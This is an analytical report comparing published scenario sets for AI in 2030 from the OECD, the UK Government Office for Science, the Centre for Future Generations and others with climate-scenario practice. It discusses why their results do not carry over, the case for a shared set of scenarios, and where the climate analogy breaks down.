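| Hobbs and colleagues, four scenarios, February 2026 | Mid-2030 | Speed of progress | Nine abilities rated 1 to 5, and task lengths in seven fields | None | OECD | Anyone may copy and adapt it with credit |
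| Government Office for Science, five scenarios, June 2026 | 2030, with notes to 2040 | Six uncertainties, from capability to global cooperation | A score of 1 to 5 on each uncertainty | None | UK government | Anyone may copy and adapt it with credit |
| Centre for Future Generations, five scenarios, 2025 | Up to 2032 | Speed of progress, and how few developers lead | Largest training run, and a score on a test of AI research | None | The think tank itself | Published method and list of parameters |
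| Karger and colleagues, three scenarios, March 2026 | Ability in 2030, the economy in 2030 and 2050 | Speed of progress | Forecasts of growth, work and wealth | Supplied by the people surveyed | Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker | Working paper with the full scenario texts |
| Korinek and colleagues, three scenarios, 2026 | 2030 | Size of AI's economic effect | Seven inputs, with GDP, wages and unemployment as results | None | Anthropic | Working paper with its inputs listed |

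Most of the sets don't give probabilities for their scenarios, although their authors often have some idea of what is likely. Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine technical experts, who mostly expected AI in 2030 to match the two middle scenarios, "Progress Slows" and "Progress Continues". Some also thought the extremes were plausible. The OECD paper reports this near the end, so a reader who sees only the four scenarios could easily take them as equally likely.

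### Why results do not carry over

A researcher could not reliably reuse an estimate of software job losses from the "slow" scenario of Karger and colleagues in a study based on the UK's "Slow Burn", despite the similar names. In "Slow Burn", AI outperforms experts at software engineering and writes nearly all code, while in Karger and colleagues' scenario it can do only half of the one-day freelance jobs. In the OECD's "Progress Stalls", AI stays at about its 2025 level. "Slow" describes a change of pace, and the three teams measured the change from different starting points.

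The UK and OECD both use scores from 1 to 5 but define them differently. The OECD sets its levels by comparison with human abilities, while the ends of the UK's scale mark the plausible range for 2030. A UK capability score of 1 therefore means AI substantially better than today's, and would correspond to 3 or 4 on several of the OECD's scales.

Even the meaning of "day" differs. Hobbs and colleagues stop their projections at 43,830 minutes, which they call roughly a month. A calendar month does contain that many minutes, but the tests behind the projections count hours of work, and someone working 40 hours a week would need more than four months to reach that total. The other figures also use 24-hour days. For "Progress Continues", the OECD starts from 137 minutes, and eight doublings bring that to 585 hours, which the paper gives as 24 days.

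In the OECD's "Progress Slows" scenario, the best systems complete software tasks of two days, which means 48 hours of work, or six working days. In the "moderate" scenario of Karger and colleagues, systems do jobs that take five days, presumably working days. The tasks are therefore similar in length, although the figures make one look more than twice as long as the other. The scenarios still differ in reliability, because the OECD's systems succeed half of the time and those of Karger and colleagues can do almost all of the jobs.

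The gaps are wider for the economy. If the "rapid" scenario comes true, the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect annual US growth of 3.5 per cent. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, growth in 2030 is 15.4 per cent. The difference does not measure how far the two groups disagree about AI, because the Anthropic Institute's researchers assumed that people would use AI on 60 per cent of possible occasions by 2030, whereas the economists had to judge for themselves how fast it would spread. The economists' figure also comes from a forecast that runs to 2050.

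The labour figures also measure different things. The Anthropic Institute's model produces an unemployment rate, while the survey asked about labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. A laid-off accountant who keeps applying for jobs raises the unemployment rate and leaves participation unchanged. If she gives up looking, she lowers participation and no longer counts as unemployed.

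The scenario sets also treat policy differently. One of the Centre for Future Generations' (CFG) nine parameters is a binding international agreement to restrict the most powerful models. To add such a treaty to a scenario and measure its effect, as climate researchers do with policies and the SSPs, a researcher has to start with a CFG scenario that lacks one and check that nothing else in the story depends on its absence. The UK scenarios leave out only British policy, so other governments may already have made the agreement that the researcher wants to test.

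### Several groups forecasting on the same scenarios

The closest AI equivalent to a climate model comparison uses people instead of models. Karger and colleagues presented the same three scenarios to five groups: academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, superforecasters (forecasters with a record of unusual accuracy), and the general public.

Respondents first forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050 based on everything they knew, without assuming any scenario. They then gave each scenario a probability and forecast the same quantities assuming it came true. Finally, they estimated the effects of six policies, both under their own expectations and under the rapid scenario.

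An invented example shows what the second step adds. One economist thinks rapid AI is 80 per cent likely and would bring growth of 3 per cent. Another thinks it is 20 per cent likely and would bring growth of 6 per cent. Both expect growth of 2 per cent without it. Both therefore forecast average growth of 2.8 per cent, and anyone who saw only that number would think they agreed.

| Question | Answer |
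|---|---|
| Growth in GDP, all things considered (median in every group) | 2.5% a year |
| Usual government and private forecasts of growth | 2.0% in the medium run, 1.7% in the long run |
| Chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030 (average economist) | 61.4% |
| Growth if progress is rapid (economists) | 3.5% a year |
| Labour force participation in 2050 if progress is rapid (economists) | 55%, compared with 62% now |
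| Share of wealth held by the richest tenth in 2050 if progress is rapid (economists) | 80% |

About half of the fall in participation, or some 10 million jobs, would be due to AI. The respondents attributed the rest to other causes, such as an ageing population. The changes in growth and participation would be large, but the United States had similarly fast growth after the Second World War and similarly low participation before most women had paid jobs.

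The study's most useful result is that most of the variation in the long-run forecasts came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues separated this from disagreement about how fast AI will improve, which some economists, notably Tom Cunningham, have argued is the main reason people disagree about AI's economic effects. Disagreement within each group was also larger than the differences between groups, so the stereotype of excited engineers and sceptical economists explains little of the disagreement.

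That finding depends on how the respondents read the scenarios. The researchers told them that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation, social norms or practical difficulties could delay its use. Some of the disagreement about "economic effects" is therefore disagreement about diffusion, and a scenario with numbers for diffusion would help to separate the two. The rapid scenario also sets no upper limit on AI's ability. If one respondent pictured AI slightly better than people and another pictured AI far beyond them, their different forecasts would count as a disagreement about economics.

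The survey used the scenarios as baselines for policy, which few AI studies do. It also asked which policies respondents supported. Among economists, 71.8 per cent favoured retraining for workers affected by AI, 37.4 per cent a universal basic income and 13.7 per cent a job guarantee. The public supported both targeted and broad measures.

Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios, had earlier tried something similar on a smaller scale. In October 2024 it organised Threshold 2030, a two-day conference in Boston, with the forecasting site Metaculus. The organisers gave 30 economists, policy experts and forecasters three scenarios, which ranged from improved versions of existing chatbots to AI that does all cognitive work better than people.

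The participants wrote about life in each scenario, and some described unemployment of 40 per cent in the most extreme one. For the numerical forecasts, the organisers asked what the participants themselves expected, regardless of the scenarios. They expected mild changes, with 9 per cent fewer programmers and 6 per cent more doctors in 2030. The two sets of answers do not contradict each other, because somebody can think a scenario would be disastrous but unlikely. Without forecasts for each scenario, however, nobody can tell whether that explains the gap.

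The conference and the later survey each introduced three new ability scenarios, the OECD introduced four, and the UK introduced three ability levels. Although all of these describe the same year, a labour economist who wanted to combine the findings would first have to translate them into common terms.

### An informal community

The writers of AI scenarios know each other well. Convergence Analysis founded the AI Scenarios Network, an informal study group where researchers from civil society organisations meet regularly and criticise one another's scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations took part while writing its own scenarios. The Centre's advisers included Hamish Hobbs and Dexter Docherty, who later wrote the OECD's scenarios, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*.

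Hobbs and Anton Korinek, the lead author of the Anthropic Institute's paper, were later among the outside experts who advised the Government Office for Science or reviewed its work. The OECD's and the UK's fastest scenarios share an almost identical sentence about robots that handle complex tasks "in dynamic real-world environments in many industries and roles".

This helps the sets improve, but it also means they are not independent. If four teams describe AI in 2030 in similar terms, a reader may take the agreement as evidence that the description is sound, when the teams may just have talked to the same people.

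One set of scenarios has already been used in an international assessment. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, a web page that also lists other OECD work, credits the four scenarios with contributing "empirical foresight" to the International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence on AI risks by a large group of researchers. Members of the report's writing team also gave input on the scenarios, and the report's chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, was one of the nine experts the OECD interviewed. This overlap resembles the problem American delegates saw in 2006, when they argued that the IPCC could not both write scenarios and assess them.

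Within the British government, sharing has gone further. The Government Office for Science includes a case study of the Department of Health and Social Care, which used the UK set to test its plans. The department kept the framework but changed much of what was in it:

- It treated highly capable AI as a certainty, on the grounds that the question for the health service was how to use it.
- It kept only the three scenarios with advanced AI, and dropped "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier".
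- It redefined most of the uncertainties. "Adoption", for example, now includes whether the health service becomes dependent on a supplier's platform.
- It extended the scenarios further into the future.

These choices suit a health department, but if the transport department made different ones, two British reports on "Take-Off" would describe different worlds, as happened with regional versions of SSP3. The health department also included no scenario in which AI disappoints, so it cannot test what would happen to a hospital that reorganises around systems that never arrive.

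In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, called in the *Financial Times* for an AI equivalent of the IPCC. In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly agreed to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members are to assess existing research. Such a panel could give AI scenarios a large audience, but it would not produce them, just as the IPCC does not produce climate scenarios. ScenarioMIP and the consortium of IAM teams do that work for climate, and AI has no equivalent of either.

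### What a common set would need

A common set needs a host to keep the files, bring the teams together and decide when a set is out of date. The OECD is an obvious candidate because it already maintains the AI Capability Indicators and has members on several continents. But one of those members is the United States, which has pressed the International Energy Agency over its scenarios and could do the same to the OECD. The British office helps only its own government's departments and writes mainly about effects on the UK. A consortium of research groups, like the one that coordinates climate scenarios, would be more independent of any single government. But it would depend on grants, and the AI Scenarios Network has no formal structure to receive them.

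The teams would have to agree on where AI stands at the start. Each set's evidence currently ends at a different date. CFG's ends in April 2025 and the OECD's in October 2025, while the UK set uses a time horizon of 12 hours from February 2026, about five times the OECD's starting figure of 137 minutes. Part of the jump comes from a new version of METR's test, which puts OpenAI's GPT-5 at 214 minutes rather than 137. The OECD paper also gives GPT-5 a time horizon of 217 minutes in one place, probably because someone misread 2 hours 17 minutes.

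Climate modellers deal with such discrepancies by harmonisation. An AI version could be a single page listing one agreed value for each starting quantity, with its date and the version of the test that produced it. It would need only a handful of quantities, such as the largest training run, the time horizon and the share of work done with AI. For some of these, a range would be more accurate than a single value. CFG had to start its projections of automated AI research from a 2024 score because later tests covered only some of the tasks.

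The existing sets are mostly documents, with scores in charts and tables. Modellers need a data file that gives a value for every scenario, year and quantity, and the host has to number its versions. Copyright should not be an obstacle, since the OECD and UK licences already allow anyone to adapt the material. The OECD requires anyone who does so to state that the result does not represent its official views, and a shared set could sensibly require the same.

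Review has so far been by invitation. The OECD received comments from its own expert group and nine national delegations, including Brazil's and India's. CFG consulted 20 experts. The British Government Office for Science also commissioned research on public views of the scenarios in its earlier *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*. None of these processes let uninvited critics object before the scenarios were final, as ScenarioMIP did by posting its draft for comment. An open draft would be especially useful for people who think AI will change little, because few of them are likely to join a network devoted to advanced AI.

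A set also needs an expiry date. The Government Office for Science developed its first set in 2023, published it in April 2025 and replaced it in June 2026, so the first version was two years old when most readers saw it. After two years, a starting value for the time horizon is about 11 times too low if the horizon doubles every seven months, and 64 times too low if it doubles every four months.

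Replacing the set every few months would keep the numbers current, but a study of wages or schools can take two years, so the scenarios would change before it was finished. One compromise would be to fix the scenarios for two years and update their starting values every six months, with a rule for retiring them early if AI development moves entirely outside their range. The rule should require at least two different measures to agree, because a single test can be as unreliable as METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol. The host would have to keep retired versions online under their original version numbers so that readers of older studies could check what those studies assumed.

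Scenario names cause confusion. The UK and CFG sets both have a scenario called "Take-Off". In the UK version, an American partnership controls the best systems and China is close behind. CFG's version has an added ending in which many developers around the world share the lead. A shared set could avoid this by including the level of ability, the society and the year of the set as separate parts of each name. It should also ban "slow", "baseline" and "business as usual" as names, because each already has several meanings.

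Finally, the companies that build AI should not choose the scenarios. Four of the five sets have some connection with them:

- Anthropic pays for the Anthropic Institute and supplies some of its data.
- The British set's outside experts include Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Francesca Rossi of IBM.
- Karger and colleagues surveyed company employees as one of their five groups, though the money came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.
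- Kokotajlo, one of CFG's advisers, used to work at OpenAI. CFG otherwise excluded experts with direct ties to the industry.

These connections vary a great deal, from a former employee's advice to a company's budget. A company could gain from scenarios in which AI is immensely valuable or the company's own safety methods work. Grant-makers have interests too. Coefficient Giving is a major funder of research on AI risks, and the Future of Life Institute, which paid for Threshold 2030, campaigns on them. Excluding everyone with an interest would leave few people who understand the subject.

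The companies also hold the only data on the compute they use and on what customers do with their systems. A workable rule would let them submit data and comment publicly, like any other reviewer, but not vote on which scenarios to include. The host could limit the share of its budget that comes from any one source. The International Energy Agency's experience suggests that the limit would have to be low and would not be enough by itself.

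### The case against a single set

The main argument against agreeing on a set now is that researchers do not yet know what matters most. The British office designed its scenarios in 2023 around five uncertainties and treated job losses as part of one of them, "Adoption". By 2026 its reviewers thought this confused how widely people use AI with what AI does to their jobs, and the office made job losses a sixth uncertainty. If dozens of teams had adopted the 2023 framework, many of their studies would contain the same confusion, and the teams would have had a reason to resist the correction.

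The existing sets may also share blind spots. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that its scenarios generally assume more capable AI will be more widely used, and that the opposite could happen. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues seem to expect something close to that omitted future. They think substantial progress in AI is more likely than not, but they forecast growth near the historical trend, partly because they expect slow adoption. A shared set that adopted the Office's assumption would leave out a future that many economists take seriously.

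However, the same survey shows that shared scenarios do not force people to agree. Respondents read identical descriptions and still gave widely different forecasts, especially for rapid progress. Without the common text, the researchers could not have shown that the disagreement was mostly about economics. People are more at risk of agreeing too early on what to leave out of a set than on what to conclude from it, which is a reason to keep the shared part small.

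It is harder to stop readers from giving scenarios more authority than they have. The scenarios published by the OECD come from a working paper by six authors, with a notice on its second page that it should not be reported as the organisation's official view. People will still call them "the OECD's scenarios", because that is shorter and sounds weightier. Four of the five sets also have an odd number of scenarios, so readers may treat the middle one as the most likely. The designers of the RCPs chose an even number to avoid this.

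Publishing probabilities would correct some of these misreadings. The survey suggests that scenario writers could do this without agreeing on a number. They could report each group of forecasters' estimates and update them without changing the scenarios. The average economist gave moderate or rapid progress a 61.4 per cent chance, which is plainly one group's opinion at one time. But a journalist could still leave out whose opinion it was, and an official who saw that a scenario had a 10 per cent chance might stop preparing for it.

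A limited agreement would have most of the benefits at less risk. Researchers could share three or four levels of AI ability, with common starting values and a fixed expiry date, and leave each team to describe its own society and policies. A labour economist and a health department could then disagree about how quickly hospitals adopt AI while assuming the same AI abilities. Researchers who need shared assumptions about society, for example to compare how AI affects inequality in different countries, would have to write a second set of storylines. Climate researchers took six years to add theirs after the RCPs, which would be too long for AI scenarios that look ahead only to 2030.

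## Where the comparison between climate and AI breaks down

Climate modellers could run the RCPs for years without finished storylines. Gavin Schmidt points out that whether regions cooperate affects a climate model only through the resulting emissions. AI researchers can't separate the technical questions from the social ones as cleanly. This is one of several differences between the two fields, some of which matter less than they seem to.

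### No tested law between ability and outcome

Climate models all simulate warming when carbon dioxide doubles, because they share the same physics of heat and radiation. The amount of warming varies between models by a factor of about three.

Economists can't be sure even whether AI will raise or lower employment. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) cites arguments on both sides. If AI makes a service cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that firms hire more staff. But if AI puts enough people out of work, they spend less, and other firms lay off staff too.

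The effects of AI depend on people's preferences as well as on the systems' abilities, whereas carbon dioxide traps heat regardless of what anyone thinks of it. In one study that GO-Science cites, 90 per cent of people preferred advice they believed came from a human expert, even when the AI's advice was rated higher for quality. Another found that people would accept self-driving cars only if the cars were much safer than human drivers.

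Climate projections rest partly on physics, and projections of AI's effect on wages or growth have no equivalent. But physics covers only the middle of the climate chain, from emissions to warming. The integrated assessment models (IAMs) that supply the emissions share no underlying theory, and flood losses also depend on income and government. Climate researchers handle those parts by giving several models the same inputs and publishing the spread of results. AI economists could do the same, for example by having each model assume that 12 per cent of work is done with AI, though few teams have a suitable model yet.

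GO-Science's workaround is to borrow adoption rates from history. In "Slow Burn", firms adopt AI about as fast as they adopted electricity. The pace is close to that of the internet in "Open Frontier" and smartphones in "Augmented Growth". These rates are assumptions rather than laws, but a critic can look up how fast electricity spread and argue about whether AI resembles it. The method doesn't work for "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off", where adoption is faster than any precedent.

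### Nine doublings in one cycle

Researchers met to plan the CMIP7 scenarios in June 2023, and Pielke (2026) reported the final versions in *The Retreat Continues* on 15 July 2026. Over those three years, carbon dioxide in the air rose by about 2 per cent, adding roughly 0.1 watts per square metre of forcing. The designers could correct for that by updating the starting year.

AI changes much more in three years than the climate does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) estimates that time horizons, the length of tasks AI systems can complete, double roughly every four months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a similar figure for tasks that systems complete 80 per cent of the time. At that rate, time horizons would double nine times in three years, a 512-fold increase. If a system could handle two-hour tasks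 at the start, its successor three years later could handle tasks of 1,024 hours, or about half a year of full-time work.

That result depends heavily on the assumption that the doubling time stays at four months.

| Doubling time | Doublings in three years | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months | 5.1 | 35 times |
| Four months at first, then 10% longer each time | 6.7 | about 110 times |
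| Four months | 9 | 512 times |
| 89 days | 12.3 | about 5,000 times |
| Four months at first, then 10% shorter each time | 21.9 | about 3.8 million times |

The rows with a changing doubling time are invented, but the doubling time could lengthen or shorten. GO-Science attributes much of the progress to growing compute and notes that progress may slow if compute growth slows. AI that speeds up its own development would shorten the doubling time. The largest figures are also far beyond what current tests could confirm, since METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

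A 512-fold increase in the length of tasks AI can complete would not mean a 512-fold effect on society. GO-Science reports that only about one in four UK firms uses AI in 2026, and that fewer than a third of employees in those firms use it. The speed of AI progress is therefore a serious problem for researchers who study dangerous abilities, but a smaller one for those who study schools or wages, which change more slowly.

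### The British set as a test case

GO-Science's first set of scenarios shows which steps take time. GO-Science consulted experts and reviewed evidence between April and September 2023, then hurried the scenarios through review for the AI Safety Summit that November. The finished report carries the date January 2024. In it, GO-Science warned that some aspects "may also soon become dated".

In October, the UK government (2023) published a discussion paper for the summit, and it added the scenarios as an annex on 28 April 2025. Writing the scenarios took well under a year, but publishing them took another fifteen months. The climate cycle is slow partly because IAM teams have to build and check detailed emissions data. The British scenarios did not require this, so the government could have avoided most of the delay without better modelling.

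GO-Science reports that the length of software tasks AI could complete grew from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase that implies a doubling about every three months. Elsewhere the same report gives a doubling time of about seven months, which would have produced only a tenfold increase over those 23 months.

GO-Science replaced the set in June 2026 and listed the changes.

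| 2023 scenario | Closest 2026 scenario | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Adoption falls from 2 to 1 on the five-point scale, and companies find new uses for AI even if progress slows |
| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | Capability falls from 3 to 1, and open models bring more benefits |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Take-Off absorbs its themes | Augmented Growth, a new scenario, takes its place |
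| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption rises from 3 to 5 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Take-Off | Safety falls from 4 to 1, and cooperation from 2 to 1 |

Events explain only some of these changes. GO-Science lowered the capability score of "Open Frontier" because the scenario now represents a slowdown, whereas its predecessor was in the middle of the scale. It also raised the adoption score of the workforce scenario, because many firms would have to adopt AI before job losses became widespread. That reasoning also applied in 2023, so a slower process with more review might have produced a higher score then.

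GO-Science rewrote every scenario but kept its method and, with small adjustments, its list of uncertainties. Similarly, researchers updated the population and income figures for the SSPs but kept the storylines. Both cases support the compromise of fixing the structure of a shared scenario set and updating its values more often. Schmidt thinks even climate scenarios could be updated annually if funders made this a priority.

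Frequent revision introduces new errors. "Slow Burn" scores 2 for access to models in GO-Science's list of changes but 3 in the scenario itself.

### A few firms with private data

Billions of people cause emissions by driving, farming and heating their homes, and governments publish energy statistics that researchers can use to estimate the total. GO-Science names only seven frontier AI developers, four American and three Chinese. Nvidia has 92 per cent of the market for the graphics processors these companies depend on.

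AI companies keep much of the most useful information private. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) lists test results, deployment figures and observed effects among the data that companies may hold privately. More academic research does not fill the gap. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) notes that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, received more than 25,000 submissions that year, yet there was still very little evidence on what people use AI models for.

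AI is also harder to project because it has so few developers. If one of five equally large AI companies stopped training, a fifth of the world's frontier training would stop, whereas national emissions barely change if one driver in a million gives up her car. The difference is smaller for decisions made by governments, because China, the United States and the European Union together account for about half of the world's carbon dioxide emissions.

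Pouget and colleagues suggest that trusted intermediaries collect company data, remove sensitive details and pass the rest to researchers. They think government AI safety institutes are well placed to do this. Reporting requirements or legal protection could encourage companies to supply accurate figures.

A published total does little to hide each company's data when few companies report. If only two companies report their training compute and an intermediary publishes the sum, each can subtract its own figure to learn its rival's. With seven companies, each learns only the sum of the other six. The intermediary could therefore publish a world total more safely than national totals, which cover fewer companies. A world total would be enough for the starting values of a scenario set, but not for studying how one company's decisions affect the others.

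### Companies that read about themselves

Climate scenarios can also affect the outcomes they describe. A government that reads about a world 4°C warmer may cut emissions and make that world less likely, which is one reason to write such scenarios. The response usually takes years, because power stations and buildings last for decades.

An AI company can change its plans within weeks. Suppose two companies each plan to double their compute next year, and both read a scenario in which the leader takes the whole market. If they believe it and triple their compute instead, the scenario's figures will be out of date. A vivid account of an accident could slow both companies down by leading them to spend more time on testing.

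It is hard to establish how often this happens, because companies seldom publish the reasoning behind their training plans, and competition would push them to spend more even without a scenario. Writers can still reduce the risk by varying a company's decision between scenarios. The two endings of *AI 2027* do this, but they would be less useful if journalists reported only the race ending.

AI systems create another feedback loop by helping to build their successors. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic wrote that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, so the figure is weak evidence of the exact share. GO-Science expects full automation to require original insight and the ability to do work that is hard to check. Without these, it warns,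 human decisions could become the bottleneck.

Climate modellers face feedbacks too, but they can leave some until later, as Van Vuuren and colleagues do with the damage from warming. AI scenario writers can't postpone the feedback from AI speeding up AI research, because it changes how capable the systems become during the scenario.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) treats the loop as a yes-or-no parameter, set to yes when AI can make the whole research process at least three times faster. If everything behind the trend sped up that much, a four-month doubling time would fall to about 40 days. The true effect would probably be smaller, because chip factories would not necessarily work three times faster. Running each scenario with the loop on and off would show how much of the result depends on it.

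### Harms without a common unit

Climate researchers measure warming in degrees, but there is no common unit for the harms AI could cause, such as cyberattacks, unemployment, emotional dependence on chatbots or a loss of human control. GO-Science wrote in 2023 that there were no universally agreed metrics for particularly dangerous characteristics of AI.

CFG's definition of large-scale misuse shows the difficulty. It covers cyberattacks, bioterrorism or political persuasion that causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in economic damage, or a change of more than 3 per cent in election outcomes. It would include an attack that caused $101 billion in damage and no deaths but exclude one that caused $90 billion in damage and 900,000 deaths. The thresholds are still useful because people could check them against an actual event.

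Climate research has less of an advantage over AI research than it first appears to. Its agreed unit, the degree of warming, measures the cause of the harm, not the harm itself.

Some disagreements about AI are also more basic. People dispute whether a loss of control will happen at all, and governments dispute whether risk should be the main subject. Pouget and colleagues recount that Ireland's representative on the panel for an international AI safety report in 2024 found its tone "excessively negative". Many governments worry more about missing the benefits of AI than about its risks.

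GO-Science's first set of AI scenarios deliberately left out any that were largely favourable, and its second added "Augmented Growth" to balance risks and opportunities. A shared set could report several harms and benefits separately and let each group of researchers study a different one, as climate researchers do with wheat and floods. Ranking the scenarios from best to worst would then require deciding how much each harm matters, which is a political decision anyway.

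### For and against an IPCC for AI

Schmidt recalls that the climate scientist James Hansen's first three scenarios, published in 1988, projected only the long-lived greenhouse gases, the solar cycle and an occasional volcano. Modellers today also need projections of air pollution, changes in land use and water from melting ice. Researchers shared climate scenarios for decades while they added these parts, so the weakness of current AI models is not a sufficient reason to wait before sharing AI scenarios.

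Early climate models were incomplete, but they were based on a sound theory. Scientists had understood the greenhouse effect since the nineteenth century and had measured carbon dioxide in the air continuously since 1958. AI researchers have no comparable theory of how AI capabilities affect society, and METR's record of time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI models can complete, starts with models from 2019.

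Both fields also need to separate technology from policy, which is difficult. GO-Science wrote its scenarios without any UK policy, but conceded in the 2023 set that it was "implausible to imagine the UK government does nothing" before 2030. Existing policy is just as hard to remove from a projection. A modeller who projects China's recent AI progress forward already includes the effect of American chip export limits, much as a forecast of solar prices includes the effect of decades of subsidies.

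Most writers who compare AI with climate have the IPCC's assessments in mind rather than its former scenarios. Bommasani argues that many groups produce evidence about AI and that the International AI Safety Report summarises it, but that nobody has a proper process for reaching scientific agreement. He wants NeurIPS to take this on, using lessons from the IPCC:

- Governments and organisations nominate experts openly, and the selectors balance regions and disciplines.
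- The experts discuss a question until they reach a reasoned agreement, without voting.
- Where they can't agree, they use standard terms for uncertainty, tied to ranges of probability, and record dissent.
- Outsiders review the drafts.

Bommasani rejects the objection that AI researchers disagree too much for this to work, arguing that they need not agree on everything and that standard terms such as "unlikely" let them report disagreement honestly. This is a good answer for existing evidence but a less convincing one for scenarios of 2030, because experts who call an outcome "unlikely" still need some basis for that probability. NeurIPS also depends heavily on the AI industry for funding, which Bommasani thinks it can manage with conflict-of-interest rules.

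Pouget and colleagues are more doubtful about copying the IPCC as a whole. Its reports take five to seven years, and government representatives approve the summaries line by line. On that timetable, a panel that began work today would report between 2031 and 2033, after the period covered by most current AI scenarios. Critics have also accused the IPCC of making optimistic predictions to secure political agreement.

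Pouget and colleagues point to the United Nations committee on radiation, whose scientists write reports that governments do not have to approve. That arrangement works partly because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economic questions. AI science is less stable, and assessing AI involves economic questions. Pouget and colleagues therefore propose two reports. The United Nations would produce a slow, broad one with governments closely involved, and independent scientists would assess advanced AI every year. Forecasts and scenarios would go in the annual report, because governments could more easily politicise them in the United Nations report.

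AI might speed up the slower IPCC report by searching and summarising the literature, but Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2025) warn in *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* that this could undermine the IPCC's purpose. Much of the IPCC's value comes from scientists and governments working through the evidence together and accepting a common account, and software could produce the text faster without producing that agreement.

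CFG's team drew on the SSPs when it designed its scenarios, but also wrote that rapid advances, AI-assisted research and political uncertainty limit the use of historical analogies. The two are compatible, because a team can borrow a method of writing scenarios without assuming that AI will behave like the climate.

### Which climate practices carry over

| Climate practice | Use for AI scenarios |
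|---|---|
| Starting every scenario from the same observed data | Works, if every value has a date and a test version |
| Running one scenario through several models | Works, and matters more because no tested law limits how far the models can differ |
| Keeping the policy under study out of the baseline | Works as well as it does for climate, with the same trouble over past policy |
| Inviting public comment on drafts | Works, but reviewers would have weeks instead of months |
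| Describing society separately from the main driver | Works for short periods, until AI starts to change the society in the storyline |
| Choosing one model's run as the marker | Works for paths of AI ability, but is risky for jobs or growth, where one model could hide the disagreement |
| Labelling scenarios by one physical quantity | Does not carry over, so a set needs several measures |
| Projecting to 2100 and replacing the set about once a decade | Does not carry over |

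AI scenarios also need to represent the decisions of individual companies, which climate scenarios can mostly leave out. A climate modeller can treat one oil company's plans as a small part of world supply, but an AI modeller who treats a leading developer the same way could miss the event that determines which scenario the world follows.
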